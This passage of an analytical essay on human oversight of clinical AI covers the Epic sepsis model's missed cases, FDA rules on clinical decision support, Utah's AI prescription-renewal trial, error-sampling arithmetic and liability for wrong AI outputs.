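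Green would also make institutions, rather than individual reviewers, mainly responsible for oversight. Public approval could delay useful tools, and institutions fail too, as Florida's transport department did when it listed an unqualified firm as qualified to review bridge designs. But an institution, unlike an individual reviewer, can reduce the workload, refuse to buy the system, or compare results across thousands of cases.

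### The Epic sepsis model

Some failures appear only in such a comparison. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals try to treat early. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic, a maker of medical records software, to predict which patients would develop it. They adopted the model before anyone had evaluated it independently.

Sánchez describes a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, published in 2021. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which means it would rate a patient who develops sepsis as higher risk than one who doesn't 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

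Roughly the same rates would produce these results in 1,000 patients, 65 of whom have sepsis:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 21 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 776 |

A nurse would probably notice that many alerts were false, but she might accept them for the sake of catching sepsis early. The 44 missed patients are much harder to notice, because the model raised no alerts for them. A doctor who diagnosed one of them from a fever and falling blood pressure would have little reason to ask whether the model had flagged the patient. Even a doctor who did ask would see too few cases to estimate what share the model catches.

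A hospital could have measured the model's sensitivity by running it with the alerts hidden from staff and later checking its predictions against the diagnoses. At the rates in the table, about 770 patients would include 50 with sepsis. If the model had flagged 17 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 22% to 48%, which is imprecise but enough to show that the model was probably missing most cases. The hospital could then repeat the check regularly, in case its patients or the software changed.

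Monitoring also has to compare groups of patients. Sánchez describes an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted their healthcare costs, but less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it underestimated how much care Black patients needed. A doctor looking at one patient's score would have had no reason to suspect this. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

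The 2021 figures describe an old version of one product in one health system, so they are a poor guide to today's sepsis software. The rules have also changed since then. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and the US regulator's current guidance keeps software for urgent medical decisions under its device rules. However, Sánchez finds that prospective evaluations of systems in use still appear uncommon.

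### The American rule on independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinicians doesn't count as a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
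- It supports a health professional's decision about a patient.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

AI that reads mammograms or colonoscopy video therefore remains a device, while a language model that suggests treatments from written notes may escape.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued in January, explains how a company can meet the last condition. The software or its label should describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient, which could expose some errors of omission.

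The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. In one FDA example, a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems can avoid device rules, but it remains a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) calls the FDA's new approach more hands-off. The agency now says it won't enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This exception could be risky because if the software misses a second reasonable treatment, its single recommendation will look like the only appropriate one, and the clinician will have no alternative on the screen to compare it with.

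Clinicians can often meet the condition of independent review for simple advice, such as a warning that two drugs interact, but checking an open-ended diagnosis requires much of the same work as making one. Sánchez adds that many explanations of an AI's prediction are approximations that software produces after the prediction is made, so they may not show how the system reached it. The sources an AI cites can also mislead, as CORA's did.

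Time is short in routine appointments as well as emergencies. If software makes four recommendations and a doctor needs three minutes to review the basis of each, reviewing all four takes 12 minutes of a 15-minute appointment. She will probably review one or two and accept the others.

The legal test is only what the software is intended to let clinicians do. A company can therefore pass it without showing that clinicians actually do this, or that they catch errors when they do. A light rule is reasonable because the FDA should not have to approve every medical reference book, and strict rules would delay tools that prevent mistakes. But a company that relies on clinicians to catch its software's errors could reasonably be expected to plant errors in a trial and publish the share that clinicians catch.

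### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing a system where doctors check an AI's early decisions and then gradually step back. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using an AI chatbot there to renew prescriptions. State and federal laws normally let only licensed professionals do this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

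The agreement lasts 12 months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI can renew 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review them afterwards, and later they will check only a random sample. Other accounts differ. Medical Economics (2026) gives the first threshold as 250 decisions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase.

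These differences affect how much the trial can show. If 250 patients are enough for all 191 drugs, reviewers will have checked only one or two renewals for many of the drugs. Even if reviewers checked 1,250 renewals and found no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 1 in 400.

Fierce Healthcare reported results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the AI declined to renew for clinical reasons, physicians thought it had been too cautious 31% of the time.

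The 97% figure overstates the AI's performance. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Both physicians also relied on information that the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention another drug, they could both agree with the AI on a dangerous renewal. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and nobody reports testing whether they would catch deliberately wrong renewals. The state has begun an independent review.

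About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers trying to make the system misbehave had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial from the news and wrote to ask for its immediate suspension. It warned that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). A physician could correctly approve four 90-day renewals in a row without anyone noticing that the patient had gone a year without an examination. Perrone (2026) adds in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*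 that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme is a doctor.

The state declined to suspend the trial and, according to Hooper Lundy, considered the system to be operating safely. The board and the state office now have a joint working group. There is a reasonable case for continuing the trial, because patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking drugs they need, and doctors may renew prescriptions without looking closely. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the AI should have access to each patient's existing health record, and compares this with the information clinicians routinely have when they renew a drug. A better test would compare the AI's errors with those made in ordinary renewals.

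After seven months, the trial was still in its first phase, so it has shown how often physicians agree with the AI but not yet what happens when the AI acts alone.

### Which errors each arrangement catches

A dangerous error may happen once, recur in many cases or become gradually more common. Different arrangements catch each of these:

| Arrangement | Single error | Repeated error | Slow decline |
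|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every case | Often, if it is visible | Only if the reviewer recognises it | Rarely |
| Staff are tested with the AI before adoption | No, since the test comes first | If the test includes it | Only if the test is repeated |
| Experts check a sample of past cases | Rarely | Often | If samples are large and regular |
| The institution tracks outcomes for all cases | Usually too late | Often | Often |

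Suppose an AI approves 10,000 prescription renewals and doctors check a random 10% of them. If one renewal is dangerous, the doctors have a 10% chance of seeing it. If the AI makes the same mistake in 30 renewals, they have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one. Sampling is therefore a good way to find mistakes the AI repeats, such as those caused by a faulty rule about two drugs, but it does little to protect a particular patient.

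Detecting a slow decline in an AI's accuracy takes more data than one reviewer usually sees. If the error rate rises from 2% to 4%, a reviewer who sees 50 cases a month can expect two errors instead of one and probably won't notice the change. An institution that checks 1,000 cases each quarter can expect 40 errors instead of 20, which should prompt an investigation.

The reviewers may also get worse at checking. Sánchez suggests studying how often clinicians overrule the AI, but warns that a rate near zero could mean either that they have stopped checking or that the AI is accurate. Planting errors in the AI's output to see whether clinicians catch them would help distinguish the two.

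### Who is liable for a wrong output

A patient injured because a doctor approved a wrong AI recommendation may be able to sue for negligence. The claim usually depends on whether the doctor fell below the customary standard of her profession. Sánchez explains that AI makes this standard uncertain, because doctors do not yet customarily use it and are not yet negligent if they don't. A doctor may be liable for the misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information if she rejects a right one.

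Courts may soon have to settle such questions. In a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez, Daniel Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The regulator of British doctors has also received referrals about misuse of AI. A doctor may have to answer to the regulator even if the hospital pays the compensation.

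Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to have a reason other than the fact that the AI made it. This protects the doctor and gives the hospital a record of disagreements to study. Doctors who fear being sued may also order unnecessary tests, though Sánchez notes that nobody has shown this is happening.

A reviewer's liability should depend partly on what she could have seen. A pharmacist who approves a dose at twice the printed limit has a weak defence. A doctor who didn't know that a sepsis model missed two thirds of cases has a much stronger one, although she is still responsible for her own examination of the patient. The hospital or developer was better placed to discover that failure, but a patient suing them might need performance data that only they hold.

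In other fields, it is sometimes clearer who is responsible, but it may not be clearer how an injured person gets compensated. A licensed engineer is responsible for a design she has sealed, no matter what software produced it. A court can strike down a badly reasoned regulation, but that doesn't by itself compensate anyone the rule has already injured. Article 14 requires providers to make oversight possible but doesn't determine who pays when it fails. In the later phases of Utah's trial, no doctor will approve a renewal before the patient takes the drug, so an injured patient would probably have to bring a claim against the company.
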